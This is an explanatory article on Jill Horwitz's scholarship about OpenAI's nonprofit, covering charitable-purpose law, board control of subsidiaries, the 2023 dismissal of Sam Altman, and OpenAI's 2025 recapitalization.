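# Jill Horwitz on OpenAI's restructuring and the law of charitable assets

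## Jill Horwitz, OpenAI's nonprofit and the legal meaning of a charitable purpose

Jill Horwitz is an American scholar of nonprofit law and health law. Since January 2024 she has written, mostly with co-authors, about the legal position of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. That charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's technology.

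Horwitz argues that the charitable purpose stated in the founding document of OpenAI's nonprofit binds the nonprofit's board, its assets and the companies it controls. The argument rests on the law of charities and doesn't depend on any particular view of artificial intelligence. In a preface excerpted in UCLA Law's *‘Heroic’ journey* (2023), Horwitz writes that this law goes back at least to the seventeenth century and that few lawyers or judges know it well.

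### Career

Horwitz earned a law degree from Harvard in 1997 and a doctorate in health policy there in 2002, according to her UCLA Law faculty profile, *Jill R. Horwitz*. She taught at the University of Michigan from 2003 to 2012 and at UCLA from 2012 to 2025. Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's web page *Jill Horwitz* lists her as a visiting professor there in 2025 and now as Trobman Innovation Professor of Law, with a second post in emergency medicine. Much of her early research compared nonprofit with for-profit hospitals.

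At UCLA she directed the Program on Philanthropy and Nonprofits, which began in 2021 with $3.7 million from Lowell Milken, a businessman and alumnus. Another $8.05 million from Milken turned it into a research center, according to UCLA Alumni's *The Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits*. The center opened in January 2024 with Horwitz as founding faculty director and Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit and tax lawyer from private practice, as executive director. That month, Horwitz, Chan Loui and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, published their first article on OpenAI, "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries", in the journal *Tax Notes Federal*.

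### The Restatement

Horwitz's standing in the field comes mostly from a book, the American Law Institute's Restatement on charities. The ALI is a private body of judges, practitioners and academics. Its Restatements are treatises that set out the settled rules of a field, drawn from court decisions and statutes, with comments and worked examples. Where courts disagree, the drafters have to choose, so a Restatement contains some judgment about what the law should be, though much less than an academic article does. According to the ALI Adviser, the charity drafts mostly reflect existing law, note conflicts, and give reasons wherever the drafters preferred one approach to another.

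Courts treat these volumes as persuasive authority, which a judge may follow but need not, as the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* explains. They can still have a large influence. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, the federal court had to decide whether a donor may sue over a charitable gift, and two successive Restatements on trusts differed on the question. The order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026) follows the newer one, along with California cases. Courts could use Horwitz's volume, which is more recent than both, in the same way.

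Horwitz was a Reporter for the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, which made her responsible for drafting it. Marion Fremont-Smith of Harvard served as a Reporter alongside her from 2013 to 2017, and Nancy McLaughlin of the University of Utah was Associate Reporter from 2017. The institute's members approved the last draft on 20 May 2019, according to its *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations Is Approved* (2019), and the 670-page volume came out in 2021. It is the institute's first restatement on charities and, as far as possible, applies the same rules to all of them, whether they are corporations, trusts or something else. OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, and under this approach it should matter little that it is not a trust.

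None of this makes Horwitz's opinions about OpenAI the institute's. They are a scholar's arguments, and a court would weigh them as such.

### Charities and public benefit corporations

A charity is a nonprofit organization that the law obliges to pursue purposes benefiting the public. It can charge for services and run a surplus, but it has no owners to whom it could pay that surplus. A certificate of incorporation created OpenAI's nonprofit under Delaware law. The copy attached to the nonprofit's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California, provides for no stock and bars any part of the income or assets from benefiting a private person. Under the certificate, the property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the stated purposes. If the nonprofit closes, whatever remains after its debts must pass to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use.

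OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors chose the board. The certificate provides for no members, while the bylaws make the serving directors the members and give members the sole right to elect and remove directors. The two documents are hard to reconcile, but on either reading no outsider could vote a director out. This lack of outside control is a common worry about charities and one reason American states have their attorneys general supervise them.

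The directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the organization they serve. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), they owe these duties to the nonprofit entity, in light of its charitable purposes. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." Two other documents describe the directors' duties more broadly. OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of principles, says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, lists duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The paper's version is the easiest to apply because a director has to ask what the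 organization's stated purpose requires, which is a narrower question than what would be good for humanity.

A public benefit corporation (PBC), unlike a charity, is a for-profit company that can pay its shareholders. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The shareholders' return counts for its own sake, whereas a charity's board may consider investors, and must if it wants their money, only as far as this serves the charity's purpose.

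Enforcement also differs. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) pointed out that only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they strike the balance, and shareholders have an obvious reason to want it struck in their own favor. OpenAI saw the same feature as an advantage. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the form would give investors accountability and a capital structure they recognized. The letter also described Musk's rival company xAI as a PBC without a charitable mission, which suggests that PBC status alone does not show that a company has one.

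### OpenAI's companies from 2015 to 2024

For its first three years, OpenAI consisted only of the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. Hedley and colleagues put its donations at $130.5 million. Musk, a co-founder, had given about $38 million by 2020. Donations could not cover the computing power that OpenAI's research had come to need. According to OpenAI, its 2020 language model, GPT-3, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. In March 2019 the board therefore announced a structure that would let OpenAI raise money from investors while the charity stayed in charge.

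The nonprofit stayed at the top. It owned and controlled the company directly below it, OpenAI GP LLC, which had no separate existence for tax purposes. The public hardly noticed this company, but the nonprofit controlled the new business, OpenAI LP, through it. The LLC was OpenAI LP's general partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner manages the business, while the limited partners put in money and have little say.

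OpenAI LP was the "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees held interests in it and could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, 100 times for the first round. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write that the investors signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership and that the partnership would operate in accordance with the nonprofit's purposes.

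The last layer was the operating company, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The professors call it OpenAI LLC and place it beneath the partnership, which owned the majority, with OpenAI GP LLC as the operating company's manager. In its order in *Musk v. Altman*, the court calls it OpenAI Global, LLC and says it replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors. The accounts differ on the company's exact place in the structure, but in both the nonprofit kept control. The company's operating agreement warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation."

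Microsoft's terms look less like a donation. According to the court's order, it invested $1 billion in OpenAI LP in 2019 for rights to as much as $20 billion in profits, then $2 billion in 2021 for rights to as much as $12 billion. In January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI Global for rights to as much as $60 billion, a cap that would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. In total, Microsoft committed $13 billion for rights to as much as $92 billion, before the yearly increases.

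The nonprofit would receive residual returns only after investors reached the partnership's profit cap, which an OpenAI witness testified was "north of $250 billion". In its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders estimated that the nonprofit would receive no more than 2 percent of profits until Microsoft reached its cap. The estimate relied partly on press reports because the contracts are not fully public.

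After the 2019 change, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit side. OpenAI says the nonprofit received fair value in the form of a capped stake, priced by an independent valuation, on top of its claim to everything above the caps. Even if that is right, the charity gave up the direct means of doing its work and kept only a distant claim on profits and the power to direct the for-profit.

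That power was considerable on paper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, though it later had a non-voting observer there for less than a year.

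Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz accepted the design as a serious attempt to put the charity's purposes above profit, but they cautioned that even the most careful structure fails unless the directors carry out their duties. The board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 prompted them to write.

### Two versions of the purpose

If the purpose governs the whole enterprise, its wording matters, and OpenAI has worded it two ways. Under the certificate of 8 December 2015, the nonprofit existed to provide "funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The resulting technology was to benefit the public, and the nonprofit would "seek to open source" it "when applicable," which means releasing it for anyone to use and modify.

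On 23 April 2020, a date Hedley and colleagues take from the amended document, the purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Conducting or funding research became one means to that end. The nonprofit replaced the open-source clause with a commitment to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit "when applicable." The new wording closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's Charter, which was already in use when the board created the partnership in 2019.

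The 2024 post by Horwitz and her co-authors quotes the original text, which was by then almost four years out of date, and leaves out the word "funding". *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, which Chan Loui and Horwitz published in Bloomberg Law in February 2025, quotes the current text. The mistake doesn't undermine the earlier post's account of control, which requires only that some binding purpose exist. But any argument about open source depends on the date, because the date determines which promise was in force.

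The petitioners to California's attorney general made that argument, saying that money given before the amendment, and products OpenAI developed with it, remained subject to the old purpose and could not lawfully be used for the new one. Musk made most of his donations before April 2020. But the phrase "when applicable" is loose, and the petitioners conceded that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI. Horwitz did not make the petitioners' claim. She and her co-authors wrote more cautiously that Delaware cases treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's purposes, and that how tightly existing assets stay tied to a particular purpose depends on the state and on the restrictions attached to them.

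The verb "ensure" in the newer text describes an outcome, which OpenAI could serve without building AGI first, or at all. Under the Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. Chan Loui and Horwitz also read the purpose as protecting humanity rather than winning a race to build AGI.

OpenAI's lawyers quoted the "ensure" wording in their May 2025 letter, but a few pages later they gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity." This small change affects the case for giving investors what they want. If the purpose is to develop AGI, falling behind better-funded competitors defeats it, and the case is strong. If the purpose is to ensure a good outcome, the board must show how keeping up would help. OpenAI can again cite the Charter, where it maintains that an organization needs to be at the cutting edge to have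 any effect on how AGI turns out, but that is a claim about means and needs evidence.

OpenAI's legal purpose is the one in the certificate, and looser statements of its aims do not settle such questions. Under the October 2025 agreement with California, the certificate's existing text stayed in place through the recapitalization. The mission line on OpenAI's tax returns has changed repeatedly, as Fortune (2026) showed by comparing the versions. The return for 2020, the year of the amendment, still gave the goal as advancing "digital intelligence".

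Chan Loui and Horwitz write that the founders of a nonprofit "make a public promise that the entity will advance its stated legal purposes." Because the promise is to the public, neither the founders nor a later board can release the organization from it on their own. To change the purpose, they must meet the law's conditions, with the attorney general taking part and, typically, a court deciding.

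## How a charity's board is supposed to control a for-profit company

A charity may own a business and share its profits with outside investors, but the business still has to serve the charity's purpose. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui argued in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control* (2024) that all of OpenAI must ultimately advance the purposes of its parent nonprofit.

On their account, the purpose binds the nonprofit's directors through their fiduciary duties. The directors in turn control the companies below. The companies' own agreements then rank the purpose above profit, so that everyone who invests has accepted the same order of priorities. OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, that it might never make one, and that it could put all its cash back into research. An investor who accepted those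 terms would find it hard to complain later that the board had put the mission first. Horwitz told the newsletter Transformer that the arrangement was "very carefully structured" to protect the nonprofit's control, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*

These controls can fail even if the documents don't change. Directors may favor their own interests or someone else's. They may have the power to dismiss an executive but lack the information to know when they should, or they may be unable to make a dismissal last. The agreements also protect the charity's purpose only until someone rewrites them.

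### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job.

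*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts what followed. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision moments before the public, pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. When the board refused, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. By 22 November the board had given in. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

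In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a short version of their article "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz point out that most of the directors who dismissed Altman were independent and had no interest in the for-profit companies. These directors seemed worried that they were losing the ability to supervise him, including the ability to tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. If so, the professors write, they were acting responsibly and fulfilling their fiduciary duties.

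If a board cannot find out what its chief executive is doing, it cannot judge whether the company serves the charity's purpose, even if the company is serving it well. The argument doesn't require that Altman had betrayed that purpose or that any product was unsafe.

During the crisis, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. If the directors owe their duty to the nonprofit in light of its purposes, that reply was right in principle, because the company is only a means to those purposes. But it would have been hard to act on, because the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in the company, and directors who let the company collapse would have needed good grounds for thinking this would better serve the nonprofit's purposes.

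The new board set up a committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately and had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

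Most of this is compatible with the professors' argument. A board that doesn't trust what its chief executive tells it will have trouble supervising him, which is the condition they set. They also argued only that the directors acted responsibly, not that they had no choice. The findings about process are harder to reconcile with their argument, since directors owe a duty of care as well as loyalty, and people with a good reason to act can still act carelessly. The review itself is weakened by the fact that the committee that commissioned it belonged to the board that had replaced the one under review, and that OpenAI released only a summary.

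The dismissal failed because OpenAI's employees could leave and its largest investor was ready to hire them. The professors wrote that the employees' letter might have meant more if the signers had not stood to cash in on a company reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Petitioners to California's attorney general made a stronger charge, that money alone had moved the employees, and OpenAI's lawyers later called it outrageous and unsupported. The professors had questioned how much weight the letter deserved, without claiming to know anyone's motives. A large financial interest is a reason to give the letter less weight, even if the signers were sincere.

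After the reinstatement, Microsoft also gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to the nonprofit's meetings. Aprill and Horwitz (2025), in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, cite "The Saga of OpenAI" for the view that a nonvoting member "can distort board decision-making". That passage concerns student representatives at universities, but the worry applies at least as well to an investor's representative. Directors may speak less freely about Microsoft's interests in front of its representative, and the observer hears their deliberations but does not owe a director's duties. OpenAI's lawyers replied to the petitioners that the observer had stayed out of any part of a meeting that could create a conflict. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024.

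### The rule for hospital joint ventures

Charities faced the problem of control long before OpenAI, especially in health care. A nonprofit hospital that needed money would put its whole operation into a new company owned jointly with a for-profit partner. Aprill and Horwitz write that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) at first forbade tax-exempt hospitals to do this, then changed course during the 1980s and 1990s. Its ruling *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) explained which ventures were acceptable by comparing two hypothetical hospitals.

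In the venture that the IRS approved, the charity chooses three of the joint company's five board members, so its appointees can outvote the partner's on budgets, payments to the owners, the choice of key executives, large contracts and changes in the hospital's services. The company's governing documents state that the board's duty to promote the community's health overrides any duty to make money for the owners. An unrelated firm manages the hospital. None of the charity's officers or directors has an interest in the partner, and those who arranged the deal were not offered jobs or other inducements.

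In the other venture, each side has three board seats, so the charity can block a decision but cannot make one on its own. No clause in the documents puts the charitable purpose above profit. A subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital under a contract that the subsidiary can renew at its own discretion, and the chief executive and chief financial officer both used to work for the partner. FindLaw's *IRS Issues Ruling Setting Standards for Hospital Joint Ventures* explains that the IRS did not approve this arrangement.

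The ruling is based on the IRS's practice of attributing a partnership's activities to its partners, which means the charity is treated as doing whatever the joint company does. If the company benefits private investors more than incidentally, the charity can lose its tax exemption, so it needs both the votes and the clause. Its appointees might feel free, or even obliged, to maximize profit if there were no clause, and the charity would have to rely on its partner to honor the clause if it didn't have the votes.

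Horwitz stated the principle more broadly in October 2024. She told the Associated Press, as Beaty reported in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (2024), that when the nonprofit and for-profit sides of a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always win. Ensuring this, she said, is "the job of the board first, and then the regulators and the court". The IRS ruling decided only when a hospital keeps its federal tax exemption. Directors owe their duties under state law, and they would still owe them if the charity lost its exemption.

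OpenAI's 2019 structure was much like the approved hospital venture, in that the nonprofit's board was in control and investors had agreed that the mission came before profit. But the hospital company's owners receive returns in proportion to what each put in, whereas OpenAI's profit caps put its investors ahead of the nonprofit. The IRS listed proportional returns among the facts it relied on, so OpenAI could not rely on the ruling alone to show that its own structure qualified. The ruling is even less of a guide to the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, because it concerns companies taxed as partnerships and OpenAI's business is now a corporation.

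### Directors who serve two organizations

A majority of the votes helps a charity only if the people casting them act on its behalf. Aprill and Horwitz's 2025 article is about directors who have reasons to act for someone else. It starts from section 2.02(a) of the Restatement, which requires directors to act in good faith and in a way they reasonably believe to be "in the best interests of the charity in light of its purposes". Because of the last phrase, directors who make a charity larger or richer have not met the duty unless this also advances its purpose. The charity's own documents may modify the duty but not cancel it.

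Directors most obviously break the duty of loyalty when they take something that belongs to the charity. Aprill and Horwitz focus more on directors who take nothing but feel bound to another group or organization. A student on a university's board, for example, may feel unable to vote for anything that burdens students. In a hospital system, closing a local hospital may serve the system's purpose but defeat the hospital's, so anyone with duties to both faces a conflict. Aprill and Horwitz answer that the law is the same however a director was appointed. While sitting on a charity's board, a director owes loyalty to that charity in light of its purposes.

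When the same person owes duties to both parties to a contract, the usual remedies are disclosure, which means telling the other directors about the conflict, and recusal, which means not voting. Section 5234 of the California Corporations Code applies to contracts between a nonprofit corporation and another organization that share a director. The shared director's presence does not make the contract invalid if the board knows the material facts, including the other directorship, and approves the contract in good faith with enough votes from the remaining directors. If the board skips that procedure, the contract can still be valid, but only if it was "just and reasonable" for the nonprofit when the board approved it.

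Aprill and Horwitz do not apply these rules to OpenAI, and the following example is not theirs. Suppose a charity plans to buy $10 million of computing services from a company it controls. All eleven of the charity's directors are at the meeting, and approval takes six votes. One director, Lee, also sits on the company's board. The charity wants a low price and the company wants a high one, so Lee cannot push for the best deal for both. Lee discloses the other directorship and all material facts about the contract to the board. If six other directors vote in favor, the approval is valid without Lee's vote. If only five do and Lee casts the sixth vote, the contract must be just and reasonable to be upheld. In either case, Lee may stay in the room and argue for the contract, because the section does not forbid it.

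According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a page that critics of the company published in October 2026, nine of OpenAI's eleven directors sit on both boards. The other two cannot supply six votes. Aprill and Horwitz write that when most of a board has the same conflict, recusal "seems inappropriate and perhaps impossible". The board then has to rely on the contract being fair, and Aprill and Horwitz advise it to record how it reached its decision. Section 5234 also allows approval by a committee, so the two directors who are not on both boards could perhaps approve the contract if the board may delegate the matter to them, which would make them mainly responsible for protecting the charity.

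The California section may not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Aprill and Horwitz still recommend the procedure as good practice for people whom one charity appoints to another charity's board.

### The decision of May 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It reversed that part of the plan on 5 May 2025. Altman told employees that OpenAI had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Fortune, 2025). The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit appointing its directors and owning a large block of its shares.

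Horwitz was not convinced that this amounted to control. If the nonprofit only appointed people and decided whether the company would go public, she asked in Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), "then how is the nonprofit purpose going to continue to control the subsidiary?" Choosing who runs a company does not ensure that they run it for the charity's purpose. Axios added that the company's directors would be paid and have a financial incentive to maximize profits. From the experience of nonprofit hospitals that had merged with for-profit ones, Horwitz concluded that such combinations need outside oversight and that the organization itself should pay for it.

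OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's powers more fully in their 15 May letter to California's attorney general, which responded to the petitioners. The nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors, and it could remove any of them at any time and for any reason. Significant decisions, including a change to the mission or a sale of the company, would also need its consent. The lawyers cited Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as an example of a nonprofit that pursues its mission through a company it controls.

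The right to remove directors at will gives the nonprofit more power than Horwitz had described. But the nonprofit can use it only after something has gone wrong, and only if its own directors know about the problem and want to act. If the same people sit on both boards, they would have to remove themselves. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), the nonprofit's board could in theory dismiss OpenAI's leaders again, but Altman's influence over it made this extremely unlikely. Mozilla isn't much of a precedent because its foundation owns the whole company, as Fried and Reiter point out, so it has no outside investors to satisfy.

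The critics' strongest argument concerned the duties of the company's directors. In a follow-up to its open letter, the Not For Private Gain coalition pointed out that the existing company's operating agreement put the mission above all else. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such duty unless OpenAI wrote one into the new certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's lawyers effectively confirmed the change. They said that profit in the existing business was "always subordinated to the social mission", while the new company's directors would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. In the terms of the hospital ruling, the charity would keep its voting power but lose the clause that put the mission first.

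OpenAI restored part of that clause when it completed its recapitalization in October 2025, which Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The nonprofit remained in control, and the new certificate made the mission the only consideration on safety and security issues. On all other issues, the company's directors still have to balance the mission against other interests.

### The risk of too much control

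Horwitz and her co-authors mostly worry that the nonprofit's directors will do too little for its purpose, while Fried and Reiter, who write about corporate law at Harvard, worry that such directors may do too much. Fried and Reiter call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Nothing in the guardians' pay or tenure rewards them for pursuing that mission well. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where such guardians have a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

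Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to a board controlled by independent directors. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The directors had hurt the investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors when it fired Altman. He returned, most of the directors left, and some of the reportedly more safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Anthropic's investors can remove its guardians by a supermajority vote. This lowers the risk to investors, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also weakens the guardians' ability to protect anyone else.

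Their reading of OpenAI assumes that the board acted at least partly out of concern for safety, which WilmerHale rejected. They accept that the motive may have been different. But even if the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, as WilmerHale found, the dismissal backfired, since he kept his job and most of them left the board. Directors can do their duty and still leave the charity worse off, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a charity's board, including Horwitz.

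The two sides differ more sharply over whom the directors answer to. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals". Aprill and Horwitz write that a charity's directors do have a principal, the charity in light of its purposes. If Fried and Reiter are right, giving such directors power over a company means relying on their personal judgment. On Aprill and Horwitz's view, the charity's purpose limits what the directors may do, and an attorney general, but not investors, can enforce those limits. Fried and Reiter do note that the attorneys general can apparently intervene if OpenAI's nonprofit neglects its mission.

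Their evidence comes from two failures, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI. Their analysis is most useful to founders deciding whether to adopt such a structure and to investors deciding whether to buy into one. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a different position. Its assets are already committed to a charitable purpose, and its directors cannot give them up just because the arrangement is risky for investors.

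## When a charity may change its purpose or sell its control, and at what price

In a December 2024 post, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. A new PBC would run the company and issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing company for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science."

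OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise more money. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By late 2024 large companies were spending hundreds of billions on AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors would invest in it on that scale only in exchange for conventional equity. It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission." Hedley and colleagues replied in *Not for Private Gain* that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so advanced the charitable purpose.

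Investors had pressured the board through the terms of their funding. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in the fall of 2024 would turn into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, later pledged $30 billion of a $40 billion funding round, but would invest $10 billion less if OpenAI did not convert by the end of 2025.

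In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control before any court had decided whether the plan was lawful. Chan Loui and Horwitz had argued in February that it was probably unlawful.

### The test for a new purpose

Their argument uses cy pres, the procedure by which a court replaces a charitable purpose that has failed. After the Reformation made Catholic masses illegal, English courts had to find new uses for hundreds of trusts that had paid for them (New York Community Trust, 2024). In the classic version of the doctrine, a court asks whether the donor had a general charitable intent beyond the failed purpose, then looks for a new purpose that carries out the gift "as nearly as possible."

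Chan Loui and Horwitz write in their Bloomberg Law article that the court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The court considers the proposed replacement only if it finds one of these conditions, and the replacement must be as near as possible to the old purpose.

They write that ensuring AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more assets than it needs to pursue it, but OpenAI was complaining that it had too few. That leaves impracticability, which they call "ill-defined and rarely applied". They doubt that a court would find a purpose impracticable because investors disliked its constraints.

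They thought OpenAI would probably fail the second step too, because grants for health care, education and science have little to do with ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a May 2025 letter that the nonprofit would use the company's research in its charitable work. That would bring the grants closer to the original purpose, but spreading AI's benefits is only part of that purpose, and a foundation that gives away AI tools has no way to stop the company from releasing a dangerous one.

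It is less certain that a Delaware court would apply this test to OpenAI, because cy pres developed for trusts and restricted gifts, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation. The American Law Institute's Restatement covers both trusts and corporations and has a chapter on changes to a charity's purposes and organization, but it doesn't bind Delaware courts. The Bloomberg Law article cites no Delaware decision.

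A charitable corporation can also amend its certificate, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2020. It is harder to say what happens to the assets it already has. In *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (2004), the law professor Evelyn Brody treats this question separately from changing the restrictions on a gift. In their *Petition for Attorney General Action*, the California nonprofits claimed that existing assets stay bound to the earlier purpose, relying on *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, a 1953 decision of the state's supreme court. Horwitz and her co-authors were more cautious on this point.

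Delaware case law supports a more direct objection to the plan. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the state's supreme court held that a charitable corporation has no power to take an action that poses a "palpable" threat to its charitable goals or jeopardizes its assets. Hedley and colleagues relied on this rule. Under it, a court would ask whether giving up control threatened the nonprofit's existing purpose. No one would have to show that the purpose had become impracticable, or even that the charity was trying to change it.

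### The argument from capital

OpenAI's best defense was that giving up control would serve the nonprofit's purpose. Even complete control of a company may give a nonprofit no influence over AGI if the company has fallen too far behind. OpenAI said in its letter that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its structure. Meta planned as much as $65 billion in capital spending for 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if such companies built AGI first, a few people with no charitable mission might control it.

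Chan Loui and Horwitz answered that OpenAI's purpose is to protect humanity, not to win a race. Even if OpenAI had to stay near the front to protect humanity, it would still have to show that humanity was better off with OpenAI there than with a competitor. Hedley and colleagues noted that the most important difference between OpenAI and its competitors was the nonprofit's duty to put humanity first. The plan would have removed that difference to help OpenAI compete.

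OpenAI's Charter describes another way to have influence. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), Chan Loui alone suggested something similar for a fully independent nonprofit, which might decide that Anthropic was doing a better job and give it resources. That would take a lot of money, so her suggestion supports selling control at a high price better than it supports keeping it.

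OpenAI's change of plan weakened the argument that it had to end the nonprofit's control to raise capital. By the time its lawyers wrote to California, OpenAI planned to keep the nonprofit in control, and the lawyers cited the need for capital to defend issuing ordinary shares and becoming a public benefit corporation. If those changes were enough to attract investors, OpenAI did not need to end the nonprofit's control. SoftBank's terms suggest the same, since $30 billion of the $40 billion round would have remained without a conversion. After the October 2025 recapitalization, which left the nonprofit in control, OpenAI's valuation passed $500 billion, according to The Fletcher School.

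This is good evidence that the purpose had not become impracticable. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have raised as much under the 2019 structure, which capped profits and gave the mission unqualified priority. Investors may also have cared less about the nonprofit's control after seeing what happened when the board used it in 2023.

### Selling the company without changing the purpose

OpenAI did not accept that it was changing its purpose. In an April 2025 court filing, it said that it had had "one mission" since its founding (OpenAI, 2025). The new PBC would have adopted that mission as its stated public benefit. Chan Loui told Chicago Booth Review that she understood OpenAI's position to be that it was changing only its activities, which sounded "a little bit twisted" to her.

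OpenAI's position has some merit, because charities often sell property. A museum can sell a parking lot and buy paintings with the money without asking a court for a new purpose. But if it sells its paintings to fund swimming lessons, it has abandoned its purpose, even if its certificate still describes a museum. Control of OpenAI was more like the paintings than the parking lot, because the nonprofit did almost all its work through the company.

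In November 2024, Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui accepted that a sale might be lawful if the board decided that a spin-off would best protect the charitable purposes and the nonprofit received adequate compensation. They also wrote that turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company often takes only a board vote and some filings with state regulators. Three months later, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote that a court must typically approve a change of purpose. The two articles are consistent if the board may sell the company to advance the existing purpose but needs a court's approval to spend the proceeds on a different one. The December plan would not have met that requirement for court approval.

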